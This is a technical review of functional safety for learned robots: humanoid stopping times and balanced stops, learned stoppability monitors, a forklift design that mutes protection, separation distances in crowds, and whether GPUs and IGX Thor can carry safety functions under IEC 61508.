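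In August 2026, Ding and colleagues at Siemens published a study of how far conventional safety engineering can go with such a robot. A Unitree G1 humanoid carried a one-inch cube between two workstations in a 3 m by 1.5 m space. A conveyor enclosed most of the space, and a light curtain guarded the open side. When someone broke a beam, a safety PLC sent the robot a stop message over industrial Wi-Fi.

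The message used PROFIsafe, a protocol that numbers each message and adds a checksum so the receiver can detect lost or corrupted data. If no valid message arrives in time, a watchdog timer triggers the stop, so the radio link doesn't have to be dependable. On the robot, a software PLC on an ordinary Linux computer received the message and commanded the walking controller to bring the robot to a balanced stand.

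The response time has six parts:

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | Configuration |
| Safety PLC runs its program | 15–40 ms | Measurement |
| Wireless message arrives | 30–39 ms, or up to 192 ms before the watchdog acts | Measurement and configuration |
| Robot's computer processes the message | 5–20 ms | Measurement |
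| Robot reaches a stable stand | 0.3–1.0 s | Measurement from video |

Ding and colleagues add up the longest times and get a worst case of about 1.1 s if the wireless message takes 39 ms, or 1.27 s if the message is lost and the watchdog has to act. With a curtain that detects objects 30 mm wide, the ISO 13855 formula gives separation distances of 1.92 m and 2.16 m for these times, both greater than the 1.5 m width of the workspace. The robot may also be walking towards the curtain. At 0.5 m/s, it could cover another 0.64 m in 1.27 s, so the team limited its speed and the points it could walk to.

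Most of this time is the robot's own stopping time, which is hard to shorten. A humanoid can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but on one foot it has to complete the step first. If it brakes too hard, it may fall, which makes the protective stop itself a hazard.

The team also interrupted communication in four ways, such as switching off the wireless access point, and tested each three times. The robot reached a stable stand in all 12 trials, in 0.5 to 1.3 s. This is an improvement on the early Digit, but 12 successes rule out only a fall rate above about 22%, with 95% confidence.

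### Why the balanced stop has no performance level

In Siemens's emergency-stop example, two contactors with a known failure rate carry out the stop. In the humanoid cell, the software PLC and the balance controller take their place. The data needed to calculate a PFHD do not exist for either. The G1's computer is not safety-rated, and its balance controller is proprietary.

If one part's rate is unknown, so is the total for the whole function, however good the curtain and the PLC are. The function therefore has no PL, so Ding and colleagues do not claim PL e or SIL 3 for the complete system.

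A safety-rated computer would solve only part of the problem, because its failure rate would not cover systematic failures, such as a balance controller that always lets the robot fall when someone interrupts it halfway through a turn.

The controller also has to keep working after the stop. An open contactor stays open without power or software, but a humanoid has to balance for as long as someone is in the cell. A failed sensor or a push could make it fall onto that person.

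### Predicting whether the robot can stop

Three of the Siemens researchers also worked on a monitor that predicts whether a humanoid could stop safely from its current state. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) recorded a G1's states while it carried objects from a conveyor. They then simulated stops from these states and labelled a state safe if the robot reached its standing pose without falling or hitting anything. They trained a neural network to predict the label. To save simulation time, they sampled more from the parts of each run where the network made large errors.

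The monitor can trigger the stop before the robot reaches a state from which it could no longer stop safely, and a threshold determines how early it does so. At one setting in simulation, the network recognised 94.1% of unsafe states and 93.6% of safe ones. At the most cautious setting, it recognised 99.4% of unsafe states but only 62.1% of safe ones, so it would have interrupted the robot in more than a third of the states from which it could have stopped safely. On five new runs recorded on the real robot, it recognised 94.1% of unsafe states and 70.0% of safe ones.

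These figures are weak evidence about falling, because in most of the unsafe cases the robot's legs were still and its arms hit something as it moved to the standing pose. Falls became more common when the simulated floor had more grip, because the robot's feet no longer slid and it tipped over instead. On that floor, the monitor recognised only 74.7% of unsafe states, compared with 88.8% on the usual floor.

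Sun and colleagues argue that recognising more than 99% of unsafe states satisfies SIL 2. This resembles the SIL 2 limit for functions needed at most once a year, which may fail in up to one case in 100. A monitor that watches a working robot all day has to meet the SIL 2 limit on failures per hour instead. If the robot enters an unsafe state once an hour, missing 0.62% of them means 0.0062 misses per hour, about 6,200 times the limit. The limit applies to failures of the function, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

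A monitor also cannot help once the robot can no longer stop upright. For this case, *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) adds a damped fall, in which the joints resist movement while the robot goes down. Two networks predict whether an upright stop is still possible, and the robot attempts one only if both predicted that it was for each of the last five states.

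The learned stop succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 simulated trials that started from human movements, such as walking and turning. It was much less likely to succeed at starting speeds above 2 to 3 m/s. The team tested the two networks on 16,161 other simulated stops, of which 797 would have failed. The networks wrongly approved 31 of those 797 stops (3.89%), but also rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded.

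Each unnecessary rejection makes the robot fall. Without the networks, the robot would fall 797 times, always while trying to stop upright. With them, it would fall 31 times that way and have 2,257 damped falls. The networks are worthwhile only if a damped fall does less than about a third of the harm of a failed stop. That may be true for damage to the robot, but it is less clear for injury to someone standing next to it.

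Long and colleagues also tried five movements on a real G1, 30 times each. The stop failed 3 times for the movement rated easiest and 28 times for the one rated hardest. However, the team inferred the falls from the networks' own outputs, without recording the robot's pose, so these trials do not independently confirm the predictions.

### The planned standard for balancing robots

No published ISO standard covers this problem. According to the proposal for a new standard, posted on the website of the British trade association MTA, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482 does not address robots in industrial settings.

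ISO 25785-1, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill the gap. It covers robots with legs or wheels that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies only where the public has no access or restricted access. The standard is to address all significant hazards in intended use and foreseeable misuse, which would have to include falls. A second part will cover integrating such robots into a workplace.

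Work on the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, so publication is likely around mid-2028. By June 2026, the text had reached consultation as a committee draft, and its requirements can still change. Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the work, says the aim is to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. A manufacturer might then be free to make its robot stand, sit or stay behind a barrier, but the failure rate for a balanced stand would still be missing.

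According to 周 and 张's (2026) Xinhua report, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, China's industry ministry is consulting from 3 to 9 December 2026 on plans for mandatory standards for humanoid robots, including one on mechanical safety and one on electrical safety.

### A network that switches protection off

A forklift can stand still without power, so its safe state is not the problem. In NVIDIA's trailer-loading design, the difficulty is deciding when the forklift may drive without its usual protection. Inside a trailer, its onboard sensors mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles, and it slows to a crawl or stops. The design therefore mutes the onboard protection while the forklift is in the trailer and the loading area is empty. NVIDIA describes the stages, which would respond to a missed worker as follows:

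| Stage | What it does | If the network misses a worker |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Fixed cameras and a network track people and forklifts and report events, such as someone entering the loading area | It reports no entry |
| AI monitor | Flags unfamiliar images, blocked cameras and lost connections | It raises no alarm if the image looks normal |
| Event integrator | Combines events from several cameras and discards late or low-confidence ones | It has no entry to pass on |
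| Decision maker | Mutes or reactivates the forklift's protection | It leaves the protection muted |
| Forklift | Drives at full efficiency inside the trailer | It may not stop for the worker |

If the perception network misses a worker, the forklift can hit them even if every later stage works as designed. The decision maker relies on the network's reports, so NVIDIA's statement that it "always knows whether people are present in the loading area" is true only when those reports are correct. The decision maker runs on a separate safety-rated processor, which helps ensure that it follows its rules but cannot correct a missing report.

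The decision to mute is safety-related, as it is with a light curtain, because a wrong decision removes a protection that might have worked. If the onboard protection has to meet PL d, so does the function that can mute it.

Suppose workers enter the loading area ten times a day while the protection is muted, in a dock that runs around the clock. The upper limit for PL d then allows one missed entry in about 417,000. A network that misses one in 1,000 would miss somebody every 100 days on average. Several cameras may not help much, because the same network processes every view.

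The event integrator can also miss people by discarding low-confidence or late events. Discarding these makes sense for reports that the area is clear, but a doubtful sighting of a person should be enough to end muting, and an old report that somebody entered is still a reason to stop. Developers could make this logic safer by allowing muting only while fresh confirmations that the area is empty keep arriving.

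### What the monitor and the fallback cover

If a lamp fails or steam covers a camera, the AI monitor sends an alert, and the decision maker reactivates the onboard protection. This protection is a good fallback because it does not rely on the network. At worst, it detects the trailer wall as an obstacle and stops the forklift.

The fallback protects nobody if the monitor raises no alert, for example because a half-hidden worker does not look unfamiliar or is out of view of every camera. If somebody walks in while steam covers the camera, the system may never record an entry. Before muting resumes, the system must therefore confirm again that the area is empty, even if the image is clear.

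A detection has to be early enough as well as correct. The edge of the monitored area acts as a virtual light curtain, so its distance from the hazard depends on the total response time. If the cameras, the network, the decision and the forklift's braking together take 2 s, a worker walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m before the forklift stops. The builder must add to this the distance the forklift travels towards the worker in that time.

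According to NVIDIA, TÜV Rheinland has successfully inspected the design as a safety concept. Such an inspection can confirm that the plan is sound, but it cannot establish the miss rate in a particular dock. NVIDIA's software package for the design, *Halos Outside In Compose*, includes simulation tests, which are useful for checking the muting logic and its timing. These tests are weaker evidence about the network, because real workers may look different from simulated ones.

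### Choosing a remedy

Certifying the learned component would preserve the most freedom of movement, but it is the furthest from practical. A balance controller would probably be easier to certify than a person detector. The one in Long and colleagues' stop policy uses 93 measured values, such as joint positions and speeds, and a simulator can test it millions of times. A fall is also easier to define than what a person looks like. But the controller's failure rate of 3.6% per stop is far above the rates that safety standards allow, even considering that the movements tested were unusually varied. For the trailer network, showing a miss rate of one in 417,000 would take about 1.25 million independent entries without a miss.

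Mechanical support can make cutting the power safe again. In a small cell like Siemens's, a humanoid could wear a harness attached to an overhead rail. Contactors could then cut its power, and the builder could use their known failure rate. This would hardly work for a robot that walks through a warehouse.

Barriers are the usual alternative, and every Digit that Agility had deployed before its fifth generation worked behind them. They have to keep people out of reach even if the robot falls. In Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Agility's chief business officer objects that a warehouse cannot put plexiglass walls around each of 150 robots. The objection is reasonable for a fleet that moves around, but weaker for a fixed site such as a loading dock. A gate at the dock with a conventional safety switch could permit muting only while it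 is closed, after someone has checked that nobody is inside. Workers would lose some access, but the decision to mute would no longer depend on a network recognising them.

Builders can also restrict how the robot operates. Ding and colleagues recommend limiting walking speed to the range in which the robot can recover its balance, and limiting how often it has to stop. The results on friction suggest restricting the floor surface too. For the robot in Sun and colleagues' study, moving equipment out of the arms' path might prevent more failed stops than a better monitor would. These restrictions make failures less likely but do not establish the balance controller's failure rate.

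For humanoids that have to work near people, the most promising option is a different safe state, such as sitting. Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, can stop or sit down when it detects somebody nearby. If the seated pose is stable without power, the robot needs its balance controller only until it sits. If sitting down takes 3 s and the person stays in the area for ten minutes, this cuts the time in which a balance failure could hurt them by a factor of 200. The controller still has to get the robot down safely, and Digit uses AI to detect people.

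The right final pose also depends on the task. A humanoid that sits down while holding a heavy box over a table may drop it on somebody. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) recommends approving in advance the ways a robot can exit a task, then interrupting it at random points to check that it uses one of them.

The forklift already has a good safe state, so its builder should first look for a way to avoid muting. A laser scanner could switch to a narrower protective field inside the trailer that leaves out the walls but still covers the space in front of the forklift. The forklift would have to slow down where the cargo is close, but it could still stop for a worker the cameras had missed.

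## Can a conservative safety layer leave a robot useful in unstructured places?

A safety layer that keeps a robot away from people also limits the work it can do near them. In one factory cell, protection increased production time by 9% to 23%, depending on its design. In a dense crowd, a robot that had to keep the standard separation distance would stand still almost all the time.

### Where the distance comes from

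Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot must come to a standstill before a person can reach it. The required distance is

S = vh(Tr + Ts) + vr·Tr + B + C + Z

Here vh and vr are the speeds of the person and the robot. Tr is the reaction time before braking starts, Ts is the stopping time, and B is the distance the robot covers while braking. C allows for intrusion, as in the light-curtain formula, and Z for errors in the measured positions. This calculation used to be in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, it is now a binding part of ISO 10218-2:2025.

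Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that moves at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and then stops in 0.3 s over 0.15 m. Before the allowances, the distance is

1.6 × 0.4 + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.89 m

If a camera and a neural network add 0.3 s to the reaction time, it becomes

1.6 × 0.7 + 1.0 × 0.4 + 0.15 = 1.67 m

Most of the 0.89 m comes from assuming that the person is walking straight toward the robot. If the person stood still, 0.25 m would be enough, but the builder can't count on that, so the robot has to keep the full distance even from someone who has stopped to read a label. The stopping time is often a worst case too, measured with the heaviest load at full speed.

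The allowances must be added to these distances. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses 0.33 m for both together, which would raise the two distances to 1.22 m and 2.00 m. At a shared bench where the worker stands 0.7 m from the arm, the robot would have to stop in either case. In an aisle, whether it has to stop can depend on the sensor's delay. Suppose the aisle is 3 m wide, with a robot 0.6 m wide keeping to one side and a person 0.5 m wide keeping to the other. The gap between them is 1.9 m, so the robot with the faster sensor can drive on, while the one with the camera has to stop for everybody who passes.

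A distance that is safe under planned conditions can be too short when conditions change. In an example from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, the required distance is 1.90 m under the planned conditions. Load, floor surface, wear and dirty sensors can all change the inputs to that calculation, and in unfavourable conditions a robot 2.0 m from a person is about 0.86 m too close. If the brakes worked half as well, the required distance would rise to 2.95 m. Such changes are harder to rule out on a building site than in a factory cell, which is a reason to use larger margins in unstructured places, even though that is where they most limit the robot's usefulness.

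### What fixed and dynamic zones cost

The most useful measurements come from an electric-motor production line in South Korea, where a robot with learned controllers inserted and soldered cables without a fence. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, recorded lidar data and robot motions while the robot built ten motors with workers nearby. They then replayed the recording with different kinds of protection and compared the production time with that of a robot that never slows or stops for people. The last column applies their percentages to the robot's nominal 159 s per motor:

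| Protection | Added production time | Time per motor |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at any lidar reading within 0.2 m of the table | 23% | 196 s |
| Learned 3D monitor with fixed stop and slow-down zones | 9% | 173 s |
| Stop zones around the arm that grow with its speed | 11% | 176 s |

The live run supports the 9% figure. With the learned monitor, the robot built 108 motors in 5 hours 10 minutes, or one every 172 s, which is about 8% longer than nominal. The other figures are less certain because they come from replays, where workers can't react to the robot's changed behaviour.

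The 11% also depends on very hard braking. Kim and colleagues use a stopping time of 0.01 s and a stopping distance of 5 mm, which is about ten times the acceleration of gravity for a robot braking steadily from 1 m/s. They also assume that a person moves at 2 m/s. With the earlier example's stopping time of 0.3 s and stopping distance of 0.15 m, each stop zone would reach about 0.73 m farther, so a robot with ordinary brakes would probably lose more time.

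Dynamic zones save more time when people are constantly nearby. In *An experimental evaluation of robot-stopping approaches for improving fluency in collaborative robotics*, Scalera, Lozer and colleagues (2024) had 27 volunteers walk in and out of a small arm's workspace while it performed a task that takes 30 s without interruptions. With fixed zones, the arm could not move while somebody was in its workspace. When the controller continuously calculated how quickly the arm could stop from its current motion, the total task time fell by 60.7%.

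Scalera and colleagues achieved this saving only by replacing the worst-case stopping time with the actual one. They still assumed throughout that people move at 1.6 m/s. But the volunteers intruded far more regularly than most workers would. The system located them with a depth camera and skeleton-tracking software, so a certified version would need evidence that the tracker doesn't lose people.

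### The smallest zone is not always the best

Builders can also reduce the time lost to safety stops without putting a learned component in the safety function. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) describes how a camera recorded where people went in two working factory cells over several shifts, while a laser scanner continued to provide the protection. The researchers replayed the recorded paths against several possible protective fields, counted the stops each would have caused, and proposed the field with the lowest expected loss of time.

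A large field lets the robot move fast, but people who are only passing walk into it and stop the robot. Shrinking the field reduces these stops but requires the robot to move more slowly or brake harder. In the first example, halving the robot's speed reduces the distance from 0.89 m to 0.49 m if the deceleration stays the same. If the slower speed adds 30 s to each work cycle and each stop delays the robot by 4 s, the smaller field saves time only if it prevents at least eight stops per cycle.

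In one cell, the method reduced the protective distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells. Two cells are too few for a general estimate, and confidentiality agreements prevented the team from publishing the full data. An important advantage of the method is that the scanner still stops the robot if the camera overlooks somebody, although the recommendation gets worse. A safety engineer also reviews every proposed field before anyone uses it.

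### False stops and avoidable stops

A false stop happens when the sensor reacts to something harmless. Kim and colleagues first tried a conventional distance rule but abandoned it because it produced many false alarms in their cluttered workspace. A stop for a passer-by is different, because the scanner has correctly detected a person. Better recognition of people would prevent false stops but not stops for passers-by. Preventing those might require moving the walkway.

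Nobody seems to have published a measured rate of false stops in warehouses. *Autonomous mobile robot operations logistics* (2026) is a step towards one. Its dataset records jobs, dispatch events and robot states in a working laboratory where staff could cross or block the robot's path, and these disturbances were deliberately kept in the data. However, a laboratory may have very different traffic from a warehouse.

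The loss also depends on how many robots stop. *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario* (2025) describes how operators shut robots down while a worker removes a dropped package. Suppose 50 robots work 16 hours a day and a worker enters ten times a day for three minutes each time. Stopping the whole fleet loses 25 of 800 robot-hours, or about 3%. Stopping only the five nearest robots reduces the loss to 0.3%, but this requires a reliable way to identify them.

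### Safety layers and task success

Some safety layers make learned policies more successful. *VLSA* (2025) adds a layer called AEGIS to a policy that follows instructions in everyday language, such as "Put the bowl on top of the cabinet." AEGIS uses a control barrier function, which limits how fast the robot may approach an obstacle, and changes the policy's commands as little as possible to stay within that limit. In cluttered scenes, the robot collided less, completed more tasks and needed fewer steps with AEGIS than without it, partly because it no longer got stuck on obstacles. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) improves on AEGIS in collision avoidance and task success.

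How often a robot still completes its task under a safety layer depends partly on the quality of the sensing. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested learned filters on 50 scenes per task. Robots consistently completed more tasks when the filters received the true positions of obstacles than when they worked from images, with a similar or lower collision rate.

Too many restrictions reduce a robot's success. *ProbeAct* (2026) places safety zones around points where a policy has failed, but not after every minor error, because permanent zones everywhere would restrict the robot too much. It also switches the filter off while the robot grasps and carries an object, which is reasonable for a filter meant to improve task performance. If the filter protected fingers, switching it off as the gripper closes would be as dangerous as muting a forklift's protection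 while a worker is in the trailer.

These results don't show that a robot can protect people without becoming less useful. An arm can often avoid a vase with a small detour, but it would have to stay at least 0.89 m from a person who may move at any moment. On a crowded bench, there may be no detour that keeps that distance.

### Robots that freeze in crowds

The effect of crowding follows from the separation distance. If people are scattered at random with a density of ρ per square metre, the chance that nobody is within a distance S of a very small robot is e^(−ρπS²). For the two distances without allowances, this gives:

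| People per m² | Nobody within 0.89 m | Nobody within 1.67 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 78% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 8% | 0.02% |

At one person per square metre, even the robot with the faster sensor could move only about a twelfth of the time. People don't spread out at random, though, and in a home the average density would be misleading. A kitchen with one person in it has a low average density, but a robot that helps with the cooking has to work right next to that person.

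Ordinary navigation software can also freeze a robot in a tight crowd, even without a certified distance. A geometric planner looks for a velocity that avoids all collisions, and there may be none. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) compared one such planner, ORCA, with a learned policy in a simulated area of 3 m by 3 m. With 11 people, the learned policy reached its goal without a collision in 96.2% of runs and ORCA in 95.2%. With 21 people, the figures were 86.4% and 74.8%, although ORCA had everyone's exact position and speed.

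ORCA froze more often as the crowd became denser, while the learned policy was frozen less than 1% of the time. But in the densest crowd, the policy must have had a collision on the way to its goal in more than one run in ten, since it reached the goal in over 98% of all runs.

*EvoPlan* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a much emptier simulated factory. With ten people, or about one per 120 m², the robot kept roughly 1 m away from them and had no collisions. At higher densities it moved closer to people to keep moving, and with 50 people, or about one per 24 m², it averaged around 2.5 collisions per run.

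Trials with real people have gone better. In *HiCrowd* (2026), a robot crossed part of a crowded science museum 20 times, often with about ten people around it, without significant collisions or freezing. In *Following Is All You Need* (2025), a robot that follows suitable pedestrians drove along a 150 m campus corridor with over 40 encounters and did not get stuck, even at a narrow gate. Both robots were limited to 1 m/s.

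These trials show that a robot can keep moving in a crowd, but they are weak evidence of safety. Twenty successful crossings are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. The museum robot drove only while a supervisor held its handle. A robot passing through a narrow gate among pedestrians can hardly keep 0.89 m from all of them, so a certified separation layer would probably have stopped it.

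The claim that no fixed safety layer can leave a robot useful in homes and crowds is convincing for layers that enforce distance, but not for layers that limit speed or force, because these let the robot move while people are close.

### How far better sensing helps

One proposal is to keep the formula and improve the certified sensors. In the worked example, each tenth of a second cut from the reaction time shortens the distance by 0.26 m. That could be enough in an aisle, as with the 1.9 m gap. At a bench, even a sensor with no delay and no error would leave a distance of 1.6 × 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.63 m, which is still too far for handing somebody a tool, so the builder would also have to shorten the stopping time.

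Another proposal is to let learned perception reduce the margins while a certified sensor enforces a fixed minimum. This works if the learned part can only make the robot more cautious. For example, a learned detector could notice a worker early and slow the arm from 1.0 to 0.25 m/s. With the same deceleration, 0.1 s reaction time and 0.33 m of allowances, the required distance would fall from 1.22 m to 0.64 m. The arm could then keep working slowly with the worker 0.7 m away. If the detector missed the worker, the arm would stay at full speed and the certified scanner would stop it when the worker came within 1.22 m.

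The safety controller would have to choose between the two distances using a certified speed measurement, never the detector's output. The Siemens humanoid cell divides roles similarly. Ding and colleagues added an obstacle stop based on the robot's own lidar but left it out of the safety argument.

The learned monitor on the motor line is part of the safety function because it decides whether there is an obstacle. Kim and colleagues describe it as a research prototype that would need much more validation before it could be certified. The drop from 23% to 9% in their results shows how much such a monitor could help, but a builder who needs a certified cell can't yet rely on it.

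### Light, soft and slow robots

A robot that can touch people without injuring them doesn't need to keep its distance. ISO 10218-2:2025 covers this approach too, with limits on force and pressure for 29 regions of the body. Kim and colleagues checked their arms against energy limits from another research group. At 70% of normal speed, the more energetic arm carried up to 0.295 J, which is within the limits for a hand (0.49 J) and the chest (1.60 J) but above the limit for the face (0.11 J). To meet the limit for the face, the arm would have to slow to about 43% of normal speed, and each movement would take 2.3 times as long.

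On the motor line, the arms work below 1.2 m, so Kim and colleagues consider contact with a standing worker's face unlikely. In a home, a child's face could easily be at that height, and an adult may bend down. A robot there would therefore have to run at the lower speed whenever somebody is near.

An arm that must stay under an energy limit has to move more slowly when it carries a load. If the moving part of an arm acts like a mass of 3 kg, its kinetic energy reaches 0.11 J at 0.27 m/s. Adding a 10 kg crate lowers that speed to 0.13 m/s. Energy limits address blunt contact, but the motor-line robot holds a soldering iron that can burn somebody at any speed. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that keeping a distance will often remain the better choice for faster work. Light, slow robots therefore avoid much of the trade-off between safety and usefulness for tasks such as folding laundry, but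 not for moving heavy boxes or using hot or sharp tools.

Sensors in the robot's surface could help. In Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), Daniele Pucci distinguishes a machine that is "clever on average" from one that is "safe in the worst case". His company's humanoid, Gene.01, has a skin that senses force, contact and nearby objects, and the company plans its first shipyard tests for early 2027. A robot moving at 0.25 m/s with the reaction time and brakes of the example would have to sense a walking person at least 0.31 m away to stop before the person touches it. If the skin's range is shorter, the robot has to be light or slow enough for the contact to be harmless.

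### When people bypass the protection

Protection that stops a robot too often gives people a reason to disable it. The incentive is stronger when every stop needs a manual reset, as in the Siemens cell. Twenty avoidable stops a shift at 30 s each would add up to ten minutes of downtime. On the motor line, the robot resumes by itself once the workers have moved away.

Even occasional bypassing can outweigh a very low failure rate. At ten entries an hour, PL d allows one missed entry in 10 million. If somebody disables the protection for ten minutes in a 100-hour week, about one entry in 600 is unprotected however good the scanner is, which is nearly 17,000 times the limit.

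This is a reason to remove avoidable stops, but not to make the field smaller than the formula requires. It is hard to estimate how much bypassing a better layout would prevent, because companies have little reason to publish how often their staff disable protection. ISO 10218-2:2025 includes guidance on preventing bypassing at stations where people load and unload parts by hand.

Official changes can be slower. The companies that worked with Bajrami and colleagues were reluctant to alter a safety concept that had already passed acceptance, because any change requires a new risk assessment. In a German survey they cite, 75% of system integrators said that safety standards limit the performance of collaborative robots, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to use data to reassess a cell already in operation. Bajrami and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the protective field during planning.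 For a robot that moves between sites, they suggest selecting a suitable field for each workstation, since mobile robots already commonly switch between fields.

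## Can GPUs, Linux and ROS 2 carry safety-relevant robot software?

Many robots run their learned components on a graphics processor (GPU) under Linux, with ROS 2, an open-source set of libraries, passing messages between programs. None of the three can carry a safety function on its own yet. GPU hardware is getting close to meeting SIL 2, and some Linux products have automotive certificates, but ordinary Linux and the open version of ROS 2 lack the requirements and timing guarantees an assessor would expect. For now, a builder has to put safety functions on separate, safety-rated parts of the computer.

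IEC 61508 requires hardware with a low enough rate of dangerous failures and enough self-tests, and software with a sufficient systematic capability (SC). Other programs on the same computer must not be able to disturb the safety function. According to the ELISA Project (2026), a Linux Foundation project on Linux in safety-critical systems, the various safety standards all require developers to know, test and manage all parts of the system.

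### When a GPU gets a number wrong

Radiation, voltage noise and timing variation can flip a bit in a processor without damaging the hardware. According to *BitIR* (2026), which presents a tool for injecting such faults, a single flipped bit can crash a GPU program, make it hang or silently corrupt its result. A watchdog timer can stop the robot after a crash or a hang. A corrupted result is more dangerous because it may leave no trace in the operating system or the logs.

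The effect depends on which bit changes. Many networks use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits for the order of magnitude and seven fraction bits. A parameter of 0.5 would change as follows:

| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.504 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

*From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) examines bit flips in a language model that always picks the most likely next word or word fragment. Its output changes only if the error reverses the order of the two most likely candidates. A person detector has a similar margin, the distance between a detection's score and the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a detection scored at 0.9 survives most small errors, while one scored at 0.51 may not. This margin may not protect against large errors. *Characterizing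 the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) cites simulations in which single flips in the highest bits of a network's weights could make its output almost random.

How long the error lasts also matters. An error in an intermediate result may make the detector miss a person in one image, but at 20 images per second it processes the next one 50 ms later. An error in a stored parameter remains until the software reloads the network, perhaps at the end of the shift. A regular checksum would find it and take little time. At the 273 GB/s memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's robot computer IGX Thor, reading 200 MB of parameters takes less than a millisecond.

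Error-correcting code (ECC) memory adds check bits to each group of data. It corrects one flipped bit per group and detects two, but can miss three. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* notes that some cloud providers leave ECC off by default because it reduces usable memory and speed. A robot maker should therefore confirm that it is on.

ECC memory does not check arithmetic. If a faulty circuit adds 2 and 3 and gets 7, the memory stores the 7 with valid check bits. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the logic gates of a production-class GPU, using more than three million simulator hours. Single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors in the results. Tests that inject one wrong bit at a time, as BitIR does, may therefore represent these faults poorly. But the simulations ran small benchmark programs, so they don't show how often a person detector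 would miss somebody.

Permanent faults need other checks. IGX Thor has a built-in test for logic and memory across the whole chip. If the robot runs it only at start-up, a circuit that fails an hour later could produce errors for the rest of the shift. Between start-ups, the software could run the network on a stored picture of a person every second and compare the output with the known answer.

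Processing every image twice on the same GPU would reveal most transient errors, but a permanent fault could produce the same wrong answer both times. NVIDIA says developers can instead pair different engines on the chip, such as the GPU and the CPU. The two engines may round differently, so the comparison needs a tolerance, and the developer has to show that no dangerous error falls within it.

To claim a failure rate, the builder also has to know what share of hardware errors is dangerous. Suppose a GPU produces 10⁻⁵ silent errors per hour, one in 20 makes the detector miss a person for long enough to matter, and self-tests catch 90% of those. The remaining rate is

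10⁻⁵ × 0.05 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

which is well within the SIL 2 limit. Without a measured value for the "one in 20", the builder would have to treat every error as dangerous. The rate would then be 10⁻⁶, just too high for SIL 2. Because this share depends on the network, the fault-injection tests have to use the network that the robot will run.

### Late results and unassessed libraries

A correct result can still arrive too late. On IGX Thor, the GPU and CPU share memory. Reading a learned policy's 4 GB of parameters once takes about 15 ms at full bandwidth. If other programs use half the bandwidth, it takes 29 ms, and a person detector running at the same time also slows down. Average times measured with no other load are therefore a poor guide to the worst case.

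Hardware can limit the consequences of timing problems. IGX Thor has a watchdog for GPU programs, and its GPU can switch between tasks in hardware. A builder could set a deadline of 100 ms for each detection and stop the robot if no result arrives. At 1.5 m/s, the robot would travel at most 15 cm in that time, and the builder can add those 15 cm to the protective distance. Timing problems then cause unnecessary stops instead of collisions, as long as the watchdog is dependable.

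A converter, a compiler, a driver and several mathematical libraries sit between the trained model and the GPU. An error in any of them is a systematic failure that affects every robot running that version. TR 5469 describes the converter TensorRT as certified, but that certification would not cover a separate library for resizing camera images. If such a library shifted every image by a few pixels, the network would compute its output correctly from the wrong input.

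A developer can compare the deployed program with a reference version on thousands of images, which would probably reveal a fault that affects them all. This comparison is much less likely to reveal a fault that occurs only with a rare combination of image size and memory load. To address such rare faults, the developer needs evidence of how the supplier developed and tested the libraries, or a conventional sensor that doesn't use them.

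### What the ratings of IGX Thor mean

IGX Thor is the most prominent attempt to combine a powerful GPU with safety hardware for robots. Its Thor chip contains a GPU, a main CPU and a safety island, which is a small group of redundant processors with their own memory, power supply and clocks. A separate safety microcontroller on the carrier board monitors the chip. The Thor module does not include this microcontroller, so a robot maker who designs its own carrier board has to add one.

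In its product brief of June 2026, NVIDIA gives different ratings for different properties:

| Property | Rating under IEC 61508 |
|---|---|
| Development process of the chip | Compatible up to SIL 3/SC 3 |
| Development process of the base software, Halos Core | Compatible up to SIL 3/SC 3 |
| Control of random hardware failures in the Thor chip | Compatible up to SIL 2 |
| Control of random hardware failures in the safety island | Compatible up to SIL 3 |

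A SIL 3 development process reduces the risk of design mistakes that would affect every chip, but not the risk of a transistor failing in one robot. The ratings for random failures cover how often such faults occur and how many of them the chip detects. A safety function that relies on a single Thor chip's main processors therefore can't exceed SIL 2, even though their development process meets the rules for SIL 3.

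SIL 2 is enough for most industrial robots, which need PL d. But the SIL 2 limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour applies to the whole safety function. If the chip accounted for 6 × 10⁻⁷, the sensor, brakes and other parts would have to share the remaining 4 × 10⁻⁷. The builder has to take the chip's actual rate from the NVIDIA failure analysis supplied with the safety documentation. No rating in the table covers the miss rate of a neural network running on the chip.

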